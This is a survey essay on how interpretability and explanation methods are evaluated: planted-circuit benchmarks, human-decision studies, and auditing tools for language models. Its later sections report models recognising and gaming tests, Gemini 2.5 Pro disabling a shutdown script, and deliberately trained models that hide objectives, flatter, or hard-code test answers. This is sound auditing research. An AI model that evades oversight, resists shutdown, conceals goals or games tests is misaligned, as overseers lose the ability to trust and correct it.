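With a planted watermark, researchers know which part of the input matters, but not how the network processes it. To test tools that describe a network's internals, they need models whose mechanism they already know. They usually describe this mechanism as a circuit, which is the set of network parts and connections that carry out a particular task.

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Tracr sets the weights without training, so the builders know what every part does, but the weights look little like those of a trained network. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, is more realistic because its networks are trained. The training pushes chosen parts to play their roles in a known circuit and stops the other parts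 from affecting the output.

Once the circuit is known, scoring a method is simple. Suppose the circuit has 10 connections and the method returns 12, of which 8 are correct. Precision, the share of returned connections that are correct, is 8/12, or 0.67. Recall, the share of true connections that the method found, is 8/10, or 0.80. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), which gives 0.73. A method that returned every connection in the network would have perfect recall but very low precision.

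Many methods score every connection instead of returning a fixed list, so their precision and recall depend on the cutoff the tester chooses. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a cutoff by using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

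Mueller and colleagues trained one network with a known circuit, in the style of InterpBench, to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". They also ran the circuit-finding methods on ordinary language models doing the same task.

Nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary model, so for these models the benchmark measures how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The tester leaves the circuit alone and replaces all other activations with those from a second input that has a different correct answer. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one. With everything replaced, it scores the right name 4 points below the wrong one, and with only the circuit left alone, 2 points above. The circuit then recovers (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75, of the model's behaviour. The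 tester repeats this for circuits of many sizes and averages how far the results are from 1, so the best score is 0.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 (distance, lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (distance, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Gradient estimate, inputs version | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
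| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching replaces the signal on one connection at a time and records how much the output changes. This is slow, so the two gradient methods, both versions of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, estimate the changes for all connections together. The information flow routes method leaves the network unchanged and keeps a connection if one part's output closely resembles the next part's input.

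The inputs version does best overall across all tasks and ordinary models, but the ranking on the known circuit is partly different. Information flow routes tie with the inputs version on the known circuit, although they do far worse on both ordinary models. Exact patching does worse than random scores on the known circuit, yet it does best on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly because they could run it on only a few examples, and because it tests connections one by one when some matter only in combination. The two scores also measure different things, since a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without containing exactly the right connections.

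### Interchange interventions

The benchmark's other half tests whether a method can find where a network stores a particular variable. One of its tasks is two-digit addition, where the hypothesis is that the model works out whether to carry a one. The test, called an interchange intervention, goes as follows:

1. Write the supposed algorithm as a small program with a carry variable, and use the method under test to pick the features inside the network that are meant to hold the carry.
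2. Take a base input, 17 + 25, where the carry is 1, and a second input, 30 + 47, where the carry is 0.
3. Run the program on 17 + 25 with the carry forced to 0. It outputs 32 instead of 42.
4. Run the network on 30 + 47 and record the chosen features. Then run it on 17 + 25 with the recorded values in place of its own.
5. If the network also outputs 32, count a match.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network gives the same answer as the altered program.

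Distributed alignment search, or DAS, did best, as expected, because it learns directions in the network's activations that maximize the same score used to compare the methods, though on training examples. More surprisingly, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. In one multiple-choice task, the variable to find was the position of the right answer. On Gemma-2, DAS averaged 77% across layers, neurons 63% and sparse autoencoder features 51%.

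Here the models are ordinary, and the "known" mechanism is only a hypothesis about them. For the carry variable, the best result on Llama-3.1 was 65%, and the results on Gemma-2 were at chance. The methods may have failed to find the variable, or these models may not carry a one when they add, and we can't tell which from the scores.

A high score can also mislead. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark. One team added non-linear steps to DAS and raised its average score on Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70% for finding which country a city is in. Arad and colleagues warn that tools this flexible may find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't contain, so the gain needs further checks.

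In the circuit half of the competition, averaging four existing methods did best at finding circuits that perform the task well. Another team discarded connections whose effect switched between helpful and harmful from sample to sample, and its circuits matched the full model's behaviour especially closely. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depends on the measure. None of the new circuit methods has a score on the network with the known circuit, so their gains are only in reproducing behaviour. In their 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues still describe the lack of standard evaluation as a persistent problem.

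### Whether built models resemble real ones

The main objection to all these tests is that a model built for a test may be unlike the models people use. Mueller and colleagues note that benchmarks with known circuits use fairly simple tasks because someone has to design each circuit by hand. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses entirely synthetic data and networks, acknowledges that its settings may look primitive but argues that they let researchers examine a method under controlled conditions before deployment.

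Yang and Kim reply that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too, even though passing doesn't guarantee that it works on real images. This is a good reason to take tests with planted watermarks seriously. If a map doesn't highlight the only informative part of an image, there is little reason to trust it on an X-ray where many features matter.

The reply depends on the built model being an easier version of the real one, but the built model may just be different. Exact patching failed on the known circuit but did best on GPT-2. The difference in scoring may explain some of that, but the result still shows that failure on a built model doesn't always predict failure on a real one. Benchmarks such as Pando plant decision rules in language models, and researchers can test directly whether results on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

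To narrow the gap, Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers first train other models that are certain to use a known feature, and check whether their chosen explanation method highlights it, before they examine the real model. These models can share the real one's data and architecture, so the test is much closer to the intended use than a public benchmark is. But it covers only the features that the developers think to plant, and the 2022 study by Adebayo's group suggests that explanations are most likely to miss faults that nobody suspects.

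## Second view: an explanation must improve the work of the people who use it

People who hold the second view test an explanation by comparing the decisions that users make with it and without it. Scrambling tests and tests with planted features instead compare the explanation with the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a test should match what developers say their method does. They add that some systems, such as a machine that sorts letters by postal code, don't need explanations. A lender may need them because its idea of fairness is too abstract to write fully into the model's objective.

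*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), an earlier paper by Amarasinghe's group, gives the example of a system that lists police officers at risk of an adverse incident. Internal affairs staff could use explanations to decide which of the model's warnings to override. A test of this use should measure the precision of the final list, meaning the share of officers on it who really were at risk. How staff feel about the explanations matters much less. The department might also use explanations to choose what to do about an officer, such as reassigning someone whose risk comes from a long run of high-stress calls, and that decision needs a separate test.

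Under this view, Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical tool would count as a success because its highlights show users when to trust the model, even though they are false about the model. That seems acceptable if users only need to decide whether to accept an answer, but the highlights would mislead a developer trying to repair the model.

### How much an explanation could help

A study may find no benefit because the explanation was poor, because users ignored it, or because they had little room to improve. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to tell these cases apart.

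They first define a decision task, which consists of the possible states of the world, how likely each one is, the available actions, and a payoff u(a, s) for taking action a in state s. In their example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1.

They then imagine an ideal user who knows how the available information relates to the true state and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. With information V, this user's average payoff is

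R(V) = average over V of [max over a of E(u(a, s) | V)].

With no information about the individual case, the ideal user can only pick whichever action is best on average, which gives R(∅).

Suppose people sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, half the reviews are fake, and the payoff is the share they sort correctly. Always giving the same answer scores 50%, and an ideal reader scores 90%. People score 60% when they see the text and the model's prediction, and 66% when they also see an explanation. In this example, the framework's three main quantities are as follows.

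| Quantity | Definition | In this invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value: the most that anyone could gain from information about the case | R(case) − R(∅) | 90 − 50 = 40 points |
| Human-complementary value: the part that people's own decisions don't already capture | R(case) − R(people's decisions without the explanation) | 90 − 60 = 30 points |
| Behavioural value: the gain people actually show | people's average payoff with the explanation − their average payoff without it | 66 − 60 = 6 points |

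The theoretic value is the same for every explanation method. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal user who has the case and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed from them. An explanation can help only people who don't make full use of the case and the prediction, perhaps by pointing out a phrase they would have skimmed over. To compare methods, researchers can calculate how much the ideal user would gain from having the explanation alone, or from having it in addition to people's own decisions.

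Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, so they had a lot of room to improve. Heatmaps of influential words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). Highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Much of the gain may therefore not depend on the explanations' content.

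In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 points. One kind, which explained only the model's preferred label, contained about half of the theoretic value for the book reviews. But people could mostly get that information from the text, and almost none of the explanations added anything to their own decisions. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure before the study. They already knew the result, though, so a correct prediction about a new experiment would be better evidence.

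Every review is unique, so an ideal user could memorise the right answers. To prevent this, the researchers group similar texts and check that the ideal user does about as well on new data. Different groupings could also give different estimates.

The framework can also show that users are not making full use of a good explanation. In a third test, a language model played an investigator who had to decide, using labelled features from a sparse autoencoder, whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but even five raised the simulated investigator's accuracy by only 4 points, far less than was possible.

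### Four requirements for a realistic test

Amarasinghe and colleagues list four things that a study needs before it can show that an explanation method is useful in practice:

1. **The real task**, scored by what the organisation is trying to achieve. A retailer loses more from approving a large fraudulent payment than a small one, so a plain count of errors is not enough.
2. **Real data** from the setting, because simplified data may make a method look better than it is.
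3. **Real users**, because what experts already know affects what they get from an explanation.
4. **Sound inference**, which means enough decisions, the right comparison, and an analysis that accounts for uncertainty.

Few studies meet all four. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

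*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024), from Hullman's group, points out that researchers must also know the right answer to every case. This rules out some realistic data. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### What to compare the explanation with

If doctors do better with a model and its explanations than they do alone, the model's prediction may account for the whole gain. Amarasinghe and colleagues make this criticism of a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen. The doctors did better with the model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither, but they never saw the predictions alone. The study is therefore good evidence that the system as a whole helps, but it provides no evidence that the explanations contribute to the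 gain.

Experiments that include all three conditions show how large this error is. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the share of fat in a pictured meal was above a given level. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles, then showed them an AI's answer, and finally its explanation. Participants could change their answer at each step.

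| Correct answers | No AI | AI's answer | AI's answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat in meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | 46% | 68% | 74% |
| Visual puzzles (Cohen and colleagues) | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |

Compared with no AI, the AI with explanations looks 28 points better on the meals and about 12 points better on the puzzles. The explanations account for a gain of 6 points on the meals and a loss of 1 point on the puzzles, and the loss could easily be due to chance. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which Guo and colleagues cite, found that adding explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

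A condition without AI is still worth including, because it shows whether the model helps at all. The model's accuracy is another useful benchmark. Cohen's group told participants that the AI had been correct about 76% of the time, so participants would probably have done much better than they did by accepting every answer.

An organisation can also show users something other than an explanation, such as the model's confidence. Chen and Talwalkar describe a study of matching submitted papers to suitable reviewers, with stand-ins for the real users and task. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods found them helpful, but they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. Highlighting the passages that a paper and a reviewer's profile had in common worked better than either. Those highlights don't explain the model, but the second view doesn't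 count that as a drawback.

### What to measure

Decision quality is the obvious outcome to measure, but researchers often use forward simulation or ratings because they are easier to collect. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether these measures lead to the same conclusions as decision quality. They used a simulated AI that answered a question about each meal and was right for 75% of the meals. One kind of explanation showed four photos of meals that the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the forward simulation, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

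| | Similar photos | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Forward simulation: share who trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
| Decision task: share who trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Forward simulation did not reveal the most important difference, that people caught more of the AI's errors with the photos. Ratings in that task favoured the photos, but in the decision task people preferred the ingredient lists, even though they caught fewer errors with them. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can skip it. When they asked 11 more people to think aloud during the decision task, 8 preferred the photos, in line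 with the forward simulation ratings. So even asking people to think aloud may change how they use an explanation.

Baer and colleagues defend forward simulation as a minimum requirement. If people can't predict a model's decisions in a controlled task where prior knowledge doesn't help, the explanation hasn't taught them the model's rule. That is a fair test of understanding, but an explanation might fail it and still be useful. For example, a list of reasons could lead a fraud analyst to notice a mismatched address even if she couldn't have predicted the risk score.

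Simplified tasks can also come closer to what users need. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, note that people who take advice from an AI mainly need to know when it is likely to be wrong. They suggest asking participants to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) also checks whether what people learn from explanations carries over to a case that has no explanation, and whether they become suitably cautious when the model faces unfamiliar inputs.

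**Reliance** is how often people follow the AI's advice. More reliance helps only when the advice is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict incomes or school results with help from GPT-4o. Some saw only its prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the advice significantly more often with neutral explanations than without explanations, but no type of explanation significantly changed their accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, which may explain this result.

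Two common measures separate these cases. Both require people to answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep the right answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Someone who corrects 12 of 20 initial mistakes after correct advice, but keeps only 4 of 10 right answers after wrong advice, scores 0.6 on the first measure and 0.4 on the second.

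However, having people answer first can itself improve their decisions. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. A study that has people answer first may therefore be weak evidence about a workplace where the advice is on the screen from the start.

**Time** matters wherever staff handle many cases, but the measured time depends on when the timer starts. In the study by Marusich's group, people took longest to respond after extremely persuasive explanations. The explanations appeared word by word, and the timer started only once the text was complete, so the recorded times leave out much of the reading time, which a workplace would also have to pay for.

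Self-reported trust and confidence are the weakest evidence that an explanation improves people's work. In the puzzle study by Cohen's group, average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation, although accuracy didn't improve. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.26 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they used its explanations, so one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) used performance scores to find an advantage of one kind of explanation that a survey alone would have missed. Ratings and performance sometimes agree, as they did when Cohen's group tested law-school admission questions, but researchers have to measure performance to know whether they do.

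### How many decisions a study needs

Suppose that analysts decide 80% of cases correctly with the model's score alone, and a researcher wants to know whether explanations raise this to 85%. She wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size (80% power), and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. The standard formula for the number of decisions in each condition, or arm, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

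The two constants come from the 5% and 80% targets. With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.85, the required sample size is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900 decisions per arm.

That figure assumes that every decision is independent, but each person makes many decisions, and a careful analyst will tend to get most of them right. If each user makes m decisions, and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same user, the required number of decisions is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 decisions each and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so each arm needs about 1,760 decisions from 88 people. With 300 decisions each, the design effect is 15.95, so each arm needs about 14,400 decisions from 48 people.

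Collecting more decisions from the same few people soon stops helping. At ρ = 0.05, three analysts can never provide more information than 60 independent decisions, however many cases they review. This calculation applies when each arm has different users. If the same people work both with and without explanations, differences in their general skill cancel out. The result then depends on how much the benefit varies from person to person, which is hard to estimate from three people.

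These numbers are a reason to read some results more cautiously. In the meal study, the test behind the rise from 68% to 74% treated all 2,016 answers as independent. With 24 answers per person, a ρ of 0.05 would be enough to make that result non-significant, although Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results. The comparison between photos and ingredient lists doesn't have this problem because it was analyzed per participant.

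Small studies can also miss real benefits. Cohen's group ran a second puzzle experiment with 20 people per condition and 10 puzzles each, and found no significant difference between showing the AI's answer alone and adding explanations. But with 200 decisions per condition, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of about 13 or 14 points. Amarasinghe's group had 500 payments per condition, enough to detect a rise in plain accuracy of about 6 points. Marusich's group had 80 people make 20 decisions each for every type of advice, which is much closer to the size needed to detect a 5-point gain.

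### Cost and generality

The most common objection to such tests is that they take up too much of people's time. The fraud analysts, for example, had to leave their regular work to take part. Chen and Talwalkar propose screening methods first with simulated users, the machine-learning stand-ins from their staged scheme. When they tried this on the fraud data, the simulation produced the same negative result as the test with real analysts.

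But simulated users may miss the main way explanations help. Tests with them measure how much useful information the screen contains, and Guo and colleagues' proof shows that an explanation adds none for an ideal user who already has the case and the prediction. Explanations help people by getting them to notice what they would otherwise overlook, and a trained model may not overlook the same things. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a related problem in forward simulation, where language models that stand in for people can bypass the explanation, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that the explanation helped.

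Guo and colleagues suggest a cheaper first step, which is to run a small pilot without explanations and estimate how much people could still gain. If they could gain very little, there is no point in running the full study. The pilot can save the cost of a hopeless study, but it can't show that an explanation works.

Another objection is that a result from one setting may not hold in another. When Cohen's group tested people on law-school questions, they got 72.5% right with explanations written by a language model, 55.5% with explanations written by experts, and 48.5% with only the AI's answer. The AI would have scored 60% on its own. On the group's visual puzzles, explanations brought no significant gain. The two experiments also used different AI models, so the type of task may not be the only reason for the difference.

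Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to find patterns across settings by building a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and users' performance in each cell. The same methods might turn out to work best for tasks with similar needs, such as preventing errors at a hospital bedside and moderating social media posts, which both require quick decisions about single cases. Liao and colleagues likewise group applications by what the user is trying to do, such as debugging a model or deciding whether to follow its advice. Their evidence comes from surveys of what experts and crowd workers say they want from explanations. These surveys can suggest what to test, but filling each cell of the table requires an experiment with real users, so the cost objection still applies.

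Amarasinghe's and Talwalkar's groups largely accept that results from one setting may not hold in another. They recommend designing methods for particular tasks instead of looking for one that works everywhere. For a retailer deciding what to show its own analysts, a test on those analysts is the most relevant evidence. Such a test is less helpful to a developer who wants to sell the same explanation tool to hospitals and banks.

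## Third view: a method must tell an investigator more than cheaper means do

An investigator who suspects that a language model has a hidden fault can start by talking to it. She can ask about its goals, put it in situations where the fault might show, or read the reasoning it writes before it answers. This takes little work and needs no access to the model's internals. Tools that read the internals take more work to build and run, so on the third view they must provide uplift, meaning that they must tell her more than these simpler methods do.

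Suppose an investigator identifies the fault in 40% of attempts by chatting with the model, and in 50% when she also has a new tool. The tool's uplift is then 10 points. But if she would have identified it in 60% of attempts with a cheaper tool, she has no reason to use the new one, so researchers need to compare the new tool with both chatting alone and cheaper tools.

The second view relies on similar comparisons, but an investigator's task is to learn something true about the model, so a tool that reports plausible faults that don't exist will usually lower her score. The tool's output doesn't have to be complete or even very accurate, because a vague hint is enough if it leads her to ask a question that exposes the fault.

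### Tools that read or change activations

A linear probe is the simplest of these tools. It multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. To train one, researchers need labelled examples of what it should and shouldn't detect, such as harmful and harmless requests.

Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. Researchers record the activations on two contrasting texts, such as an honest answer and a dishonest one, and subtract one set from the other to get a steering vector v. As the model generates text, they replace each activation h with h + cv, where c sets the strength of the steering.

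A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labelled examples, so its features may point to concepts that nobody thought to look for. The logit lens takes the model's last step, which turns activations into predictions of the next word, and applies it to activations from a middle layer. This shows which words the model would predict if it stopped there. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words.

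### Sparse autoencoders against a linear probe

By early 2025, researchers had put a lot of work into SAEs, partly in the hope that the features would be the concepts a model really uses. Nobody has a list of those concepts to check the features against, so in March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported instead on whether SAEs could do a useful job better than simpler tools.

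The task was to use the activations of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, to detect whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful. To make this harder, the team added jailbreaks (wording meant to trick a model into complying) to harmful prompts and put harmful-looking text inside harmless requests, such as a request to count the words. The team trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless requests that hadn't appeared in training.

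The linear probe did better than the SAE detectors on the new kinds of prompts. The team had expected SAEs to do well there, because a detector that uses a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data than a probe that uses every number in the activation. The probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts, so it almost always scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one. A detector based on a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training data. A detector with about 20 features could, and it also did well on unseen prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

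One reason may be that the SAE loses information that matters most when the prompts change. In a second comparison, the team trained probes on approximate versions of the original activations, which the SAE had rebuilt from its features. AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on the new ones. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no feature for it.

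The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because they had helped clean the probe's training data. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before training the probe, which might otherwise have learned them. But SAEs may not be necessary for this either. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results with simple methods when they looked for accidental patterns and poor-quality data in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

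Smith and colleagues say that one failure on one task proves little about SAEs in general. They rely more on how rarely anyone had found a task where SAEs clearly beat a good baseline, since such tasks should be easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward. The team cut back its basic research on SAEs but kept them for exploring unexplained behaviour.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods first

In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025), who leads the team, doubted that it had learned much from its attempts in the first half of 2024 to make SAEs reconstruct activations more faithfully. The team learned more once it asked what people could do with SAEs. They were good at suggesting explanations when researchers had no idea what was going on, but steering vectors and linear probes did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted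 to detect or change.

Nanda recommends that researchers start from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping future models from noticing that they are being tested. Researchers can't measure progress on future models, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track the goal. Measuring makes it harder for them to fool themselves about whether a finding is true, and the link to the goal makes the finding more likely to be useful. Nanda still sees a place for curiosity-driven research, but his team tries to check after about two weeks whether it has found anything that a task can confirm.

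His leading example comes from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests because it had become good at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between prompts that described a test and prompts that described a real user, and subtracted this vector while the model ran. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of tests. The method is a single subtraction and uses nothing from the years of work on describing networks in full detail. Nanda's team thinks it unlikely, but possible, that the vector also contained concepts related to misbehaviour. If it did, subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour, and the 8% may be higher than the model's true rate when it doesn't recognise a test.

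Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Nanda's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looks like an attempt to preserve itself. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They ended the investigation there, without using any tool that reads activations.

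### The auditing game

Finding a hidden objective is harder, because the model may behave normally and deny having one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams that didn't know the objective compete to find it.

The objective involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the target model on invented documents about 52 odd preferences that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to satisfy these preferences without revealing why. An auditor might soon notice that the model added chocolate to recipes, but to win, a team had to work out that the model's objective was to satisfy reward models.

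Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that people can uncover a goal of this kind. It doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped, because the auditors also had a dataset in which a small share of the texts were the invented documents. Semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, worked well for finding them. A developer auditing a real model can't count on finding documents that describe its fault so openly.

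People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic reran it with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search the data and use interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early ideas, and pooling the findings of many copies raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. These rates may be too high, because Anthropic had developed the agent on this same game. The agent also had trouble keeping track of long investigations in a way that people don't, so the tools that helped it most might not be the ones that would help a human auditor.

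Finding a promising clue does not establish uplift, as work on an open copy of the target model shows. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, found that simple black-box methods almost never exposed the copy's objective. One SAE feature responded wherever the model gave in to a supposed preference, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. But in the ordinary version of the model, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. An auditor who found it might have dismissed it, and the researchers say they don't know whether it would have helped a team win the auditing game.

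### AuditBench

Testing tools on a single target model can't show which ones work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 target models built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. One model always flatters the user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only praise but treats everyone else normally.

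The researchers planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They also trained every model not to admit the behaviour, in a weaker or a stronger version. Each of the 14 behaviours therefore appears in four models, for 56 in total.

The investigator is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can chat with the target in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), it makes ten guesses, and another language model decides whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each set-up 16 times on each target.

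| Added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent writes messages and reads the replies | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | The target continues a piece of text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | The target writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | The target continues an answer that the tool has begun | 51.6% |
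| The same three, without generated prompts | The agent has to write each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads reports of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The agent compares normal replies with replies steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools need no access to the target model's internals. With text completion, an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied openings, the target continues them all, and the agent reads the results. This produced an uplift of 22.5 points, which disappeared when the agent had to write the openings itself.

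The five white-box set-ups were honesty steering, a second kind of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles. Their average result depended on the target.

| Target models | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|
| Trained on documents, weaker concealment | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Trained on conversations, weaker concealment | About the same, near 34% |
| Trained on documents, stronger concealment | 3.5 points lower |
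| Trained on conversations, stronger concealment | 3.8 points lower |

Even in the best of these cases, text completion with generated prompts did far better, at 86.6%. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering were the strongest white-box tools. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of target.

Gains on single behaviours were sometimes much larger than these averages. One target argues against AI regulation when a user brings up specific laws. In the version trained on documents with weaker concealment, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone. With SAEs it succeeded in 8, because features about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. For the model that praises Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped. User sampling with generated prompts worked in 14 or 15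 of 16 runs on the targets with weaker concealment, because the target kept writing user messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic.

The black-box tools' lead is also largely because of how the researchers made the targets. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour will tend to produce similar text when prompted to continue a document. Text completion scored 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have scored only about 31% on the targets trained on conversations. A model with a real fault probably won't have been trained on thousands of documents describing that fault, so the 22.5 points don't reliably indicate how much the tool would help with one.

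Each set-up had 896 runs, but runs on the same target tend to have similar results, and 14 behaviours are a small sample for predicting how a tool will do on a new behaviour.

### Why good evidence didn't always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the AuditBench tools without the agent. In one test, a language model sees all of a tool's output at once and makes ten guesses at the planted behaviour. In another, a judge who already knows the behaviour decides whether each piece of output points towards it. The researchers found that tools that scored well on such tests often failed to help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

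Agents underuse the tools or use them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could write the opening of the target's answer, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway, so it learned nothing new. The generated prompts helped because the agent didn't have to come up with its own.

Noisy tools can also lead an agent away from methods that would have worked. Models under honesty steering often confess to faults they don't have, and the agent then spends its time on those. Petri's reports had a similar effect. Most of its standard scenarios are about high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with the planted behaviours. Agents that read the reports questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the reports,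 such as self-preservation. They found a habit of deferring to users who are wrong much more often than agents with chat alone (41 of 64 runs, against 17), but they found a concern for animal welfare less often (37 of 64 runs, against 60).

Even relevant evidence may not suggest the right hypothesis. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. SAEs found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue if you already know about the cheating. The agent didn't know, and it asked general questions about puzzles and code. Black-box evidence has the same weakness. Petri's reports plainly described a model that grows more enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook this for flattery.

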